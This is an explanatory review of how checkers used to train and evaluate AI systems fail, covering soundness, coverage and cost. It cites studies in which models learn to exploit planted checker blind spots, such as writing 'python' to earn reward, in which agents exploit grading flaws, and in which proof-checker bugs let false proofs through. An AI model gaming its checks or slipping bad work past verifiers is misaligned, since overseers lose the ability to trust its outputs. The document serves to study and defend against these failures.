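In the random-error runs, Plesner and colleagues drew fresh errors each time, so the checker had no fixed blind spot for the model to discover. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted blind spots in the checker. They had the model work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a program can check the answers perfectly, which let them introduce one error at a time and track the model's true accuracy throughout.

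They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 questions per step. Then they tested each model on 500 new questions. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were right.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
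| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues call the mildest outcome *delay*, meaning the model learns more slowly but ends up at a similar level. Random errors had this effect. So did rejecting right answers in one format, because the model stopped using that format. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Almost no right answer earned a reward at first, but both models recovered, Qwen by switching to Chinese and OLMo by confusing the program that detected the language.

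Accepting answers that were nearly right led to a plateau. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost everything the model wrote, so all four attempts at a question earned the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from.

When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed. The model began to write Python-like code and make up the program's output instead of just adding the word to its usual working, so its arithmetic got worse with every reward. Even with 16 attempts per question, Qwen found the right answer to only 4.0% of questions, down from 86.2% before training. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and then mostly did the sum properly.

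To find out what separates the two cases, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. For each phrase, they measured how often the untrained model used it. They also measured its *conditional advantage*, which is how much better or worse the answers containing it were than the average answer. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase the checker accepts | Use before training | Conditional advantage | Right after training |
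|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that correlate with good answers cause a plateau, because the model keeps doing the calculations. Phrases that correlate with bad answers cause collapse if they are common at the start of training. If they are rare, the model stops using them before it learns that they earn reward. "Reason step by" came from the instructions, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

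A checker's error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm it will do. Accepting a random half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while a rule that initially accepted very few wrong answers ruined its performance. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This checker did more harm despite making fewer errors, apparently because the model learned to aim too high or too low.

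Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to end most plateaus. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model usually kept the rewarded habit alongside its correct working. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same three outcomes. But a model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that blind spot did not harm it. Because the errors were artificial and the task was simple, the experiment shows that these outcomes are possible but provides little evidence of how common they are.

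### When an imperfect checker is good enough

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict between optimistic and pessimistic studies disappears once the errors are sorted by kind. The optimistic results come mainly from random reversals, and Egashira and colleagues' random-error runs broadly agree with them. One prominent pessimistic result used wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes, which rewarded errors the model already tended to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

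Other differences come from the training set-up. In one study that used a fixed number of training steps and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, random errors lowered performance by up to 30.7 points. More steps might not have closed the gap, because the penalty can permanently limit the model's performance.

False acceptances are sometimes harmless because the model can't exploit them. In one case, weak tests for programming problems raised the reward during training by 8.37 points but left accuracy on other tests almost unchanged. In other cases, models found flaws that nobody had planted. A model trained against a judge that wrongly accepted stock openings eventually wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of its outputs. Against another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

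The direction of these findings is more trustworthy than their size. Of the review's 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and only seven tested a defence against learnable false acceptances during training.

Repairing the checker helps, but it can still be fooled. One team retrained its judge on the texts that had fooled it, which prevented all eight earlier collapses. A new search then found other texts that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

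Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what a trainer normally observes is not enough, in general, to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. These answers earn the same reward as right ones, so reward can rise while accuracy falls. They propose auditing some of the outputs independently and using the results to correct the training.

### Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026

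Even formal proof checkers, the checkers most likely to have worst-case soundness, can have exploitable flaws. In July 2026 people found two ways to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which every other statement follows. Lean (2026) released a fix for one of them on 22 July, crediting Patrick Hulin and the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol with finding it. That flaw mattered little in practice, because exploiting it required running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

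The other was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the kernel left out a check on part of certain complicated definitions, and the disproof had an invalid expression hidden there. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. They warned that the flaw worked even against comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

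A mathematician would not have run into this flaw by accident, because Lean's front end, which translates what people type into input for the kernel, catches the bad expression. Only a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel can exploit the flaw. The kernel's record on proofs written in good faith was excellent before and after the discovery, but in the worst case such a program could have made it accept anything.

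Some people suggested blocking the direct route to the kernel. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could still tamper with files or memory. The kernel has to reject bad input whatever its source.

### Several checkers at once

Lean's main defence is to check each proof again with an independent program. Kumar's disproof also got past one such program, a week-old version of nanoda. Nanoda did examine the part that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated flaw made it wrongly accept the hidden expression.

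Even if two checkers err independently on proofs with honest mistakes, an attacker can look for one proof that exploits a flaw in each. Checkers may also share a flaw. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same gap as the kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had found further mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The researcher was looking for flaws, and nobody had tried to pass off a false theorem, but the result is still good evidence that a second checker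 makes an attack harder.

Parts of Lean outside the kernel can also fail. In September, the security researcher Ilunga (2026) showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean accepted a few nonsensical lines as a proof of the theorem. The fault was in a text-handling routine outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

A stronger defence is to prove that the checker itself is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has come with four extra checkers since October. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that ordinary set theory is. Claude models wrote both the program and the proof, under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but not in its compiler. A version in another language, con-ron, reduces that risk, because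 the same fault is unlikely to occur in both compilers. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the argument is somewhat circular. Such checkers also cannot detect a mistranslated theorem, which Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) puts first among the things to examine in AI-written Lean code.

### How often producers cheat

Worst-case soundness matters less if nobody is trying to get bad work through. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a flaw in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between Max and Thomas on whether one will. Both agree that Lean was not originally designed to keep out malicious agents.

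On other tasks, AI agents already cheat. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which scripts graded how 13 leading models used software tools. The models exploited flaws in the grading at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Hardening the graders cut such exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the models' success at the tasks unchanged. If an agent tried to cheat in 1% of its runs, a user who ran it 1,000 times should expect about ten attempts. A checker's average accuracy on honest mistakes doesn't measure how many of those attempts would succeed.

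### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people who hope to supervise capable AI rely on the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputed that idea in an online exchange with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback.

Wentworth's example was computer programs that eventually stop. Anyone can write one, yet no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it stops. Christiano replied that a customer doesn't need a procedure for every case. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall can see that a twelve-inch pile is tall enough. If the pile is too close to six inches to measure easily, the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a customer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back.

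Wentworth answered that this works only if the hard cases look hard. A hostile producer searches for cases that seem fine to both the checker and the customer, so nobody knows to send them back. The checker then has to be right about every input the producer might choose, not just the common ones.

Christiano accepted that an attacker can concentrate on one hiding place while a defender has to watch them all, but proposed handing the search to other AI systems. A security flaw in a program may be extremely hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Wentworth doubted that this always holds. People would seldom notice the existence of flaws they couldn't recognise even when shown them, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist. Another participant pointed out that finding and fixing one flaw after another never shows that none are left.

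What happened with Lean that summer partly supports both sides. Gopinathan's short version made the kernel's flaw easy to confirm, and AI systems did find more flaws for the developers to fix, much as Christiano would expect. But after each repair there could still have been other flaws, and the developers turned to a proof about the checker itself. The discussion included a similar suggestion, to make the producer supply a proof with the work and reject anything whose proof is too hard to follow. This reduces completeness, since some good work will have no proof that the checker can follow. An essay or a policy recommendation may have no such proof.

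Wentworth also took the notorious unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell which lawyer has found a real flaw in the other's case. Others objected that juries may go wrong for different reasons. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) provides more direct evidence that skilled argument can persuade people whatever its merits. It found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

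The people in that study were not grading work, and an expert with time to check the facts should be harder to sway. But a producer trained to win a judge's approval can do so through better work or better persuasion, and the training rewards both equally. A human judge's accuracy on ordinary essays is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy on essays from a system trained to win the approval of similar judges. Christiano's proposal would at least give the judge a second AI system that argues against the first, though the judge would still have to decide which was right.

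## How much of what matters the check covers

*Coverage* is how closely a checker's specification matches the intended standard. Soundness and completeness describe how well the checker applies that specification. If a city wants safe taxis but only requires them to pass a brake test, a perfectly accurate test will still pass a taxi with good brakes and bald tyres, because the specification doesn't mention tyres.

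A specification can also demand too much. If the city insisted on one brand of brake pad, the inspectors would fail safe taxis that used another. Software tests often have this fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers write tests to validate a particular change, so the tests can fail other good solutions to the same problem.

### Two ways to trust a bad output

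An accepted output can be bad for two reasons. The checker may have passed an output that fails the specification, as Lean's kernel did with the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Or the output may meet a specification that doesn't describe what was wanted, as with a valid proof of a badly stated theorem.

Suppose a company rechecks 100 programs that passed its tests and finds that 30 are bad. Five fail the written specification. The other 25 meet it but are too slow to use, and the specification has no speed requirement. Tests that checked the specification perfectly would have caught only the first five.

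Grading coverage separately from soundness helps the company work out what to fix. If soundness were measured against the intended standard, it would include coverage, and all 30 programs would count as false acceptances. That total is enough for a customer deciding whether to use an accepted program, but it combines faults that need different repairs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) makes this point about Lean, where reviewing the problem statements doesn't repair a flaw in the kernel, and restricting the methods of proof doesn't restore a condition missing from a statement.

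Finding the two faults also takes different expertise. A specialist in proof checkers can find a kernel flaw without knowing which theorem was intended, but usually only someone who knows the subject will notice that a theorem has the wrong conditions.

The distinction between an unsound check and a gap in coverage depends on having a specification separate from the checker. If a customer asks for a program that sorts any list, and 20 test lists fail to expose a bug, the tests are unsound. If the customer supplied only those 20 lists as the specification, the same bug is a gap in coverage. A teacher who marks essays without a marking scheme has no separate specification, so nobody can tell which of the teacher's errors come from unsoundness and which from gaps in coverage.

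### Faults in Lean benchmarks

Developers compare AI theorem provers on benchmarks, which are collections of problems, each written in English and in Lean. The English problem is the intended standard, and the Lean statement is the specification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used benchmarks and their forks (copies that other people have revised or rearranged), a total of 13 versions with about 10,000 problems.

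One set of programs searches for statements Lean can refute, contradictory conditions, and arithmetic that Lean handles in unexpected ways. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 is 0. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a person would still have to look into, but 398 come with a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

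Neither number is an error rate. The audit counted each version separately, so the same error could be counted several times. Two versions of miniF2F, a set of olympiad-level problems, group the same 485 statements differently, and each added the same 74 findings to the count. Of the 55 warnings that Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled by hand, 13 were false alarms. The programs also miss errors that take mathematical judgement to see.

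One faulty problem comes from FormalMath, the largest of the five benchmarks. It concerns a sequence *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on, in which the terms whose positions divide *n* add up to 2ⁿ for every positive whole number *n*. The task is to prove that *n* divides *a*ₙ. The only divisor of 1 is 1, so *a*₁ = 2. The divisors of 2 are 1 and 2, so *a*₁ + *a*₂ = 4, which makes *a*₂ = 2. In the same way, *a*₃ = 6 and *a*₄ = 12. Each of these terms is divisible by its position.

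The Lean version leaves out the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the condition must also hold for *n* = 0. Lean's library gives 0 an empty list of divisors, so the sum is 0. But 2⁰ is 1, so the condition requires 0 = 1, and no sequence can satisfy it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can prove the theorem in a few lines without any number theory. It could just as easily prove that *n* never divides *a*ₙ. Lean's kernel would correctly accept both proofs, because both conclusions follow from the stated condition.

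A missing condition can also make a problem impossible. In an olympiad problem from 1991, the midpoint of every pair among 997 points is coloured red, and the solver must prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version in CombiBench, another of the benchmarks, allowed the points to coincide. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point, so the statement is false.

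These faults push scores in opposite directions. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, one prover solved three of them and another solved two. But scores fell on a corrected version of ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, because some of the original statements had been too weak. A benchmark's overall score could therefore look about right while many of its problems are wrong.

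A program can find a false statement without knowing what anyone wanted, because nobody wants a proof of something false. But finding a statement that is true but too weak requires comparing the Lean version with the original English. For example, a 1983 olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, and several Lean versions omit the second part. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models as auditors on 92 problems with known faults. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

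A strong prover can also expose a fault in a formal statement by accident. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of a Lean version of one of Paul Erdős's problems, and people noticed only then that the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended.

### A proven program with two flaws

The file-compression program lean-zip comes with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A post on the blog kirancodes.me describes a test in which a Claude agent spent a weekend attacking a copy with the theorems and documentation removed. The agent relied on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for faults. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory flaws in the verified code but found two flaws elsewhere.

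One flaw, in the code that reads archive files, let an attacker disable the program. The proof was correct, but its specification covered only compression and decompression, so that code had not been verified.

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, which compiled Lean programs use for jobs such as reserving memory. In every version of Lean up to then, the runtime could overrun a block of memory. The proof covers the program as written in Lean, but users run a compiled version, so the guarantee relies on the runtime working correctly. Developers could extend the proof to the archive reader, but no theorem about lean-zip's own code would have revealed the runtime flaw.

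Even for compression, the guarantee that decompressing a file returns the original is narrow, because a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets it.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge

Maintainers of open-source software projects decide which proposed changes to merge. Tests show whether a change works on the tested cases, but maintainers also care whether other programmers can understand and extend it.

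METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares passing a project's tests with being ready to merge. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, which is a tiny sample. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. By a rough estimate, a person would have needed an average of 26 minutes to fix one of these four, compared with 1.3 hours to do one of the tasks from scratch.

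The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is stronger evidence because actual maintainers did the reviewing. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of these changes had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them, so their verdicts were noisy. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

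One of their reasons was that some changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. If the specification is to fix the problem without breaking anything, passing those changes was a soundness error in the tests. Another reason was that some changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which is a gap in the tests' coverage. The models had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

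Newer models also fall short of maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers wrote down what a change to their project would need before they merged it. In one task, a program prints warnings from many places, and the model has to send them all through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same warning either way, so a test of the program's output can't distinguish the two versions. But if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, only the first line of a long warning will go to the new place.

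Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) uses stricter criteria than the previous version. It reported a best score of 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5, which had scored 54.6% on that previous version. The new tasks are also larger, so the criteria may not explain the whole drop. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a coding agent.

The gap also appears outside code. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

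A maintainer can also approve a change that doesn't meet the intended standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence of an improvement.

### Rewarding the measured part of a job

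Narrow coverage does more damage when the producer is rewarded for passing the check. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) with a model of an employee whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Because time and energy are limited, effort on one part can make effort on another harder. A bonus for the measured parts then draws effort away from the rest.

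Suppose a programmer's job is to write code that passes tests and is readable, and the employer can measure only the first. The programmer enjoys some work but gets tired. The next unit of tested work is worth 6 to the programmer, plus the bonus, minus the amount of tested work already done, minus half the amount of readability work. The next unit of readability work is worth 6, minus the readability work already done, minus half the tested work. The programmer stops when neither is worth doing. If *t* is tested work, *r* is readability work and *b* is the bonus per unit of tested work, then

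*t* + *r*/2 = 6 + *b* and *r* + *t*/2 = 6,

which gives *t* = 4 + 4*b*/3 and *r* = 4 − 2*b*/3. The last three columns of the table show what the work is worth to the employer, before pay, under three different assumptions.

| Bonus | Tested work | Readability work | Value if *t* + *r* | Value if *t* + 3*r* | Value if *t* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
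| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

Every two extra units of tested work reduce readability by one unit. If the two are equally valuable and their values add, the trade raises the total value. If readability is worth three times as much, any bonus for tested work makes the result less valuable. If each is worthless without the other, a small bonus helps and a large one ruins the result.

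In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, the best bonus depends on the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The bonus should be smaller if the measure is noisy or the employee dislikes risk. If the displaced work is worth as much as the measured work, the employer should pay no bonus, however accurate the measure is. The model can therefore account for fixed wages in jobs where good objective measures exist.

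The model applies only loosely to AI systems, since they don't get tired. But if a clumsy special case is the easiest way to pass a test, training on the test alone will favour it, because the test doesn't penalise unreadable code.

### When narrow coverage does no harm

A bonus for tested work is harmless if the two kinds of work don't compete. Without the "minus half" terms in the example, the programmer would do 6 units of readability work whatever the bonus. If the two kinds of work help each other, perhaps because clear code is easier to get working, the bonus increases both. If those terms are "plus half" instead, a bonus of 3 raises tested work from 12 to 16 and readability work from 12 to 14.

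A narrow check is also fairly safe if the producer gains nothing by passing it, as with a thermometer reading that a patient has no reason to fake. Otherwise, somebody has to check what it leaves out. For example, Lean can check a proof while a mathematician reads the theorem statement, as long as the mathematician knows that Lean doesn't check the statement.

Some omissions don't matter to the user. METR notes that the two projects in its first study are large and mature, with very high standards for documentation and style. A script that someone will run once and delete doesn't need to meet those standards.

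### Measuring coverage without a full statement of the standard

Coverage is hardest to measure where it is most likely to be poor. Measuring it requires comparing the specification with a complete list of what people want, and if they could write that list, they could use it as the specification.

However, people can often recognise a fault that they wouldn't have thought to list. A researcher can take a sample of outputs that meet the specification and ask the people who wanted them how many are good enough, much as METR did with its maintainers. A low share means the specification leaves out a lot. Asking the same question about outputs that fail the specification shows whether it also demands too much.

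Lu and colleagues describe a more active search for gaps. Each task's writer acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a bad solution to pass, which exposes omissions in the criteria. The writer also produces a good solution that differs from the reference one, to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Any bad solution that passes proves there is a gap, but a writer who finds none may have overlooked one.

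Two people who search separately for omissions can roughly estimate how many they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 and the other finds 10, with six on both lists. The second person found half of the omissions the first person found, so they probably found about half of all the omissions, which puts the total at about 20. Together they have listed 16, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will often be too low, because an omission that one person overlooks is probably hard for the other to see too.

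These estimates depend on who judges the outputs and which outputs they see. Maintainers who merge a supposed optimization that doesn't make the code faster will also overestimate how well their criteria cover speed. A sample of ordinary outputs may also be misleading about a producer that optimizes against the specification, like the students who padded their essays to get higher scores from an automatic marker.

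People who want policy advice may also want different things from it. A finance minister may want a pension reform that saves money, while a pensioner may want one that protects incomes. A specification that lists only costs covers most of what the minister wants but little of what the pensioner wants. A larger sample won't produce a single coverage figure that fits both.

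## What a check costs

A check can be sound and cover everything that matters but still cost too much to use. "Cheap to verify" can refer to any of four costs.

- Cost per check: the price of a single verdict.
- Relative cost: the cost of one check divided by the cost of producing the output.
- Building cost: the one-off expense of making the checker, for example by writing tests or an answer key.
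- Cost of accuracy: what it takes to bring the checker's errors down to a chosen rate.

The table applies them to some of Wei's examples, assuming that the contest problem has a numerical answer.

| Task | One check | Compared with producing | Building the checker | Very few errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Under a second by computer | Far less | A short program | No extra cost |
| Sum of two 900-digit numbers | Under a second by computer | About the same | A short program | No extra cost |
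| Facts in an essay | Hours of reading | Often more | Little to build | More readers and better sources |
| Contest problem, no answer key | Solving it again | About the same | Nothing to build | Several independent solutions |
| Contest problem, answer key | Under a second by computer | Far less | Solving it once | A carefully checked key |

A computer can check the long sum by redoing it, which takes almost no time but is no faster than producing the answer was. No check can be much faster, because any digit could contain a mistake that makes the sum wrong, so the checker has to read all of the roughly 2,700 digits. The sum belongs with the Sudoku if we grade by the time a check takes, but it is closer to the essay if we compare that time with the time needed to produce the answer. Someone who doesn't trust the answer therefore saves no time by getting another person to do the addition.

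An answer key makes each check quick, but somebody has to solve the problem first. The key saves no work if there is only one answer to check, but in a contest with 1,000 entrants, graders can check every answer against the same solution.

### Hard to find, quick to check

Computer scientists compare the work of checking an answer with the work of finding one through the class NP, the set of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that can be checked in *polynomial time*. This means that the number of steps in the check grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

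For example, suppose we want to know whether any selection from a list of 60 whole numbers adds up to a given total. There are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, so a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 36 years to try them all. If someone supplies a selection that works, checking it takes at most 59 additions. A faster search method splits the list in half and needs only about a billion steps, but for 200 numbers even that method needs about 10³⁰.

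Membership in NP guarantees only that a solution can be checked quickly. Many problems in NP can also be solved quickly, such as deciding whether two numbers have a given sum. Most computer scientists believe that other problems in NP cannot be solved quickly.

The guarantee also applies only when some selection reaches the total. When none does, there is sometimes a short proof, such as that every number in the list is even and the total is odd. But most computer scientists doubt that a short proof exists in every such case, and without one the checker may have to repeat much of the search. Likewise, a delivery company can quickly confirm that a proposed route is under 500 kilometres, but may find it very hard to confirm that no shorter route exists.

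A check that runs in polynomial time can still take a long time. The time needed to check a formal proof depends on its length, and some formal proofs now run to millions of lines.

### When a checker pays for itself

Suppose a human check costs $200, while an automatic checker costs $50,000 to build and $1 per use. The checker saves $199 per output, so it recovers its building cost by the 252nd output. After 10,000 outputs, its average cost is $6 per output, including construction.

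This calculation assumes that the checker is as accurate as the human. If, for every 100 outputs, the checker lets through two bad ones that the human would have caught, and each does $5,000 of damage, the added cost averages $100 per output. The saving then falls to $99 per output, and the checker takes 506 outputs to pay for itself. If each bad output does $10,000 of damage, the added cost is $200 per output and the checker never pays for itself.

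The break-even point also applies only if one checker works for every output. FrontierCode needs new criteria for every task. Writing them makes sense for a benchmark that many models will attempt, but a maintainer reviewing one change would do better to read the change.

### Making a finished proof checkable

Mathematicians who use Lean don't have to build the checker, but someone has to rewrite each proof in a form Lean can check. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) quotes a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took a 40-hour week.

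OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives timings for the company's proof about fluid motion. Its agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it in another 17 hours, about a fifth of the time it took to find.

The ratio of the costs could be quite different, because about 10,000 agents worked on the search at once and OpenAI gives no such number for the formalization. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, but did not divide it between the two stages. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the pieces of words that language models write. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion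 tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, 130 billion would cost $6.5 million, which is similar to Bubeck's estimate but only a rough figure, because the model that found the proof has no public price.

Cook guessed that a research page takes 20 times as much effort to formalize as a textbook page. On that basis, people would have needed 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper, and Cook concluded that the cost had fallen by four orders of magnitude. But the 17 hours measure how long the job lasted, not how much computing it used, so the cost probably fell by much less.

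Once the Lean version exists, each further check takes little effort. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the published collection of Lean files, gives two commands for fetching the library and building the proofs.

Other projects in 2026 show how widely the cost of formalization varies. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents formalized a known proof of the theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and generating about six billion tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that those tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize the same theorem, though the grant also covers other work. Checking the agents' proof takes a lot of computing by Lean's standards. Buzzard found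 that, on a machine with 96 processor cores, it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib.

In a low-cost example, *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) spent about $100 on language model subscriptions. A script sent the same short instruction to a coding agent between 1,000 and 2,000 times, and the agent tested its work with Megalodon, a fast proof checker. The agent worked through a large part of a 241-page textbook, which would take people about 9,600 hours to formalize by a 2005 estimate. The project was still unfinished, and some proofs had gaps.

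### Paying for fewer errors

A user who needs fewer errors can repeat a cheap check or pay for a better one. Suppose an automatic judge costs 10 cents per output and accepts 20% of bad outputs, while an expert costs $200 and accepts 5%. If errors were independent and every check had to approve, three experts would accept one bad output in 8,000 for $600, and five runs of the judge would accept one in 3,125 for 50 cents.

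The judge is less of a bargain than it looks because runs of one model are rarely independent. If the judge accepts the same 10% of bad outputs every time, no number of runs can bring its false acceptance rate below 10%.

Full replication means redoing the work from scratch, for example by rerunning an experiment with new samples. It can reveal a faulty measurement that no reader of the original report would notice. It also takes about as much time and money as the original work, so few people can do it for every output.

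Using the cheap check first often saves money. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are good, and that the judge rejects 5% of good outputs while the expert rejects none. If the expert reads everything, the bill is $200,000, and the expert accepts all 100 good outputs and 45 bad ones. If the judge first checks each output once, it passes 95 good outputs and 180 bad ones. The expert reads only those 275 and accepts the 95 good ones and 9 of the bad. This loses five good outputs but cuts the bill to $55,100, about a quarter of the original. The drop from 45 accepted bad outputs to 9 depends on the expert and the judge making different mistakes. If the judge also passes the 45 bad outputs that the expert would accept, all 45 still get through.

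How much a user should spend on a check also depends on how much doubt there was to begin with. Buzzard put the chance that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct at 99.9%, so formalizing it could remove very little doubt about the theorem. The same spending would be much easier to justify for a new proof nobody has read.

### The backlog of software flaws

Suppose that finding a flaw in a program costs $1,000 and checking the report costs $200. Checking is a sixth of the $1,200 total. If AI reduces the cost of finding a flaw to $10 and checking still costs $200, the total falls to $210, and checking is 95% of it. The total can't fall below $200, however cheap finding flaws becomes. If 1,000 reports now arrive each month and reviewers can check only 100, the queue grows by 900 a month.

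Human review also limited the search for security flaws in open-source software in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and by 2 November its published count had reached 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17%, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). In October, Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

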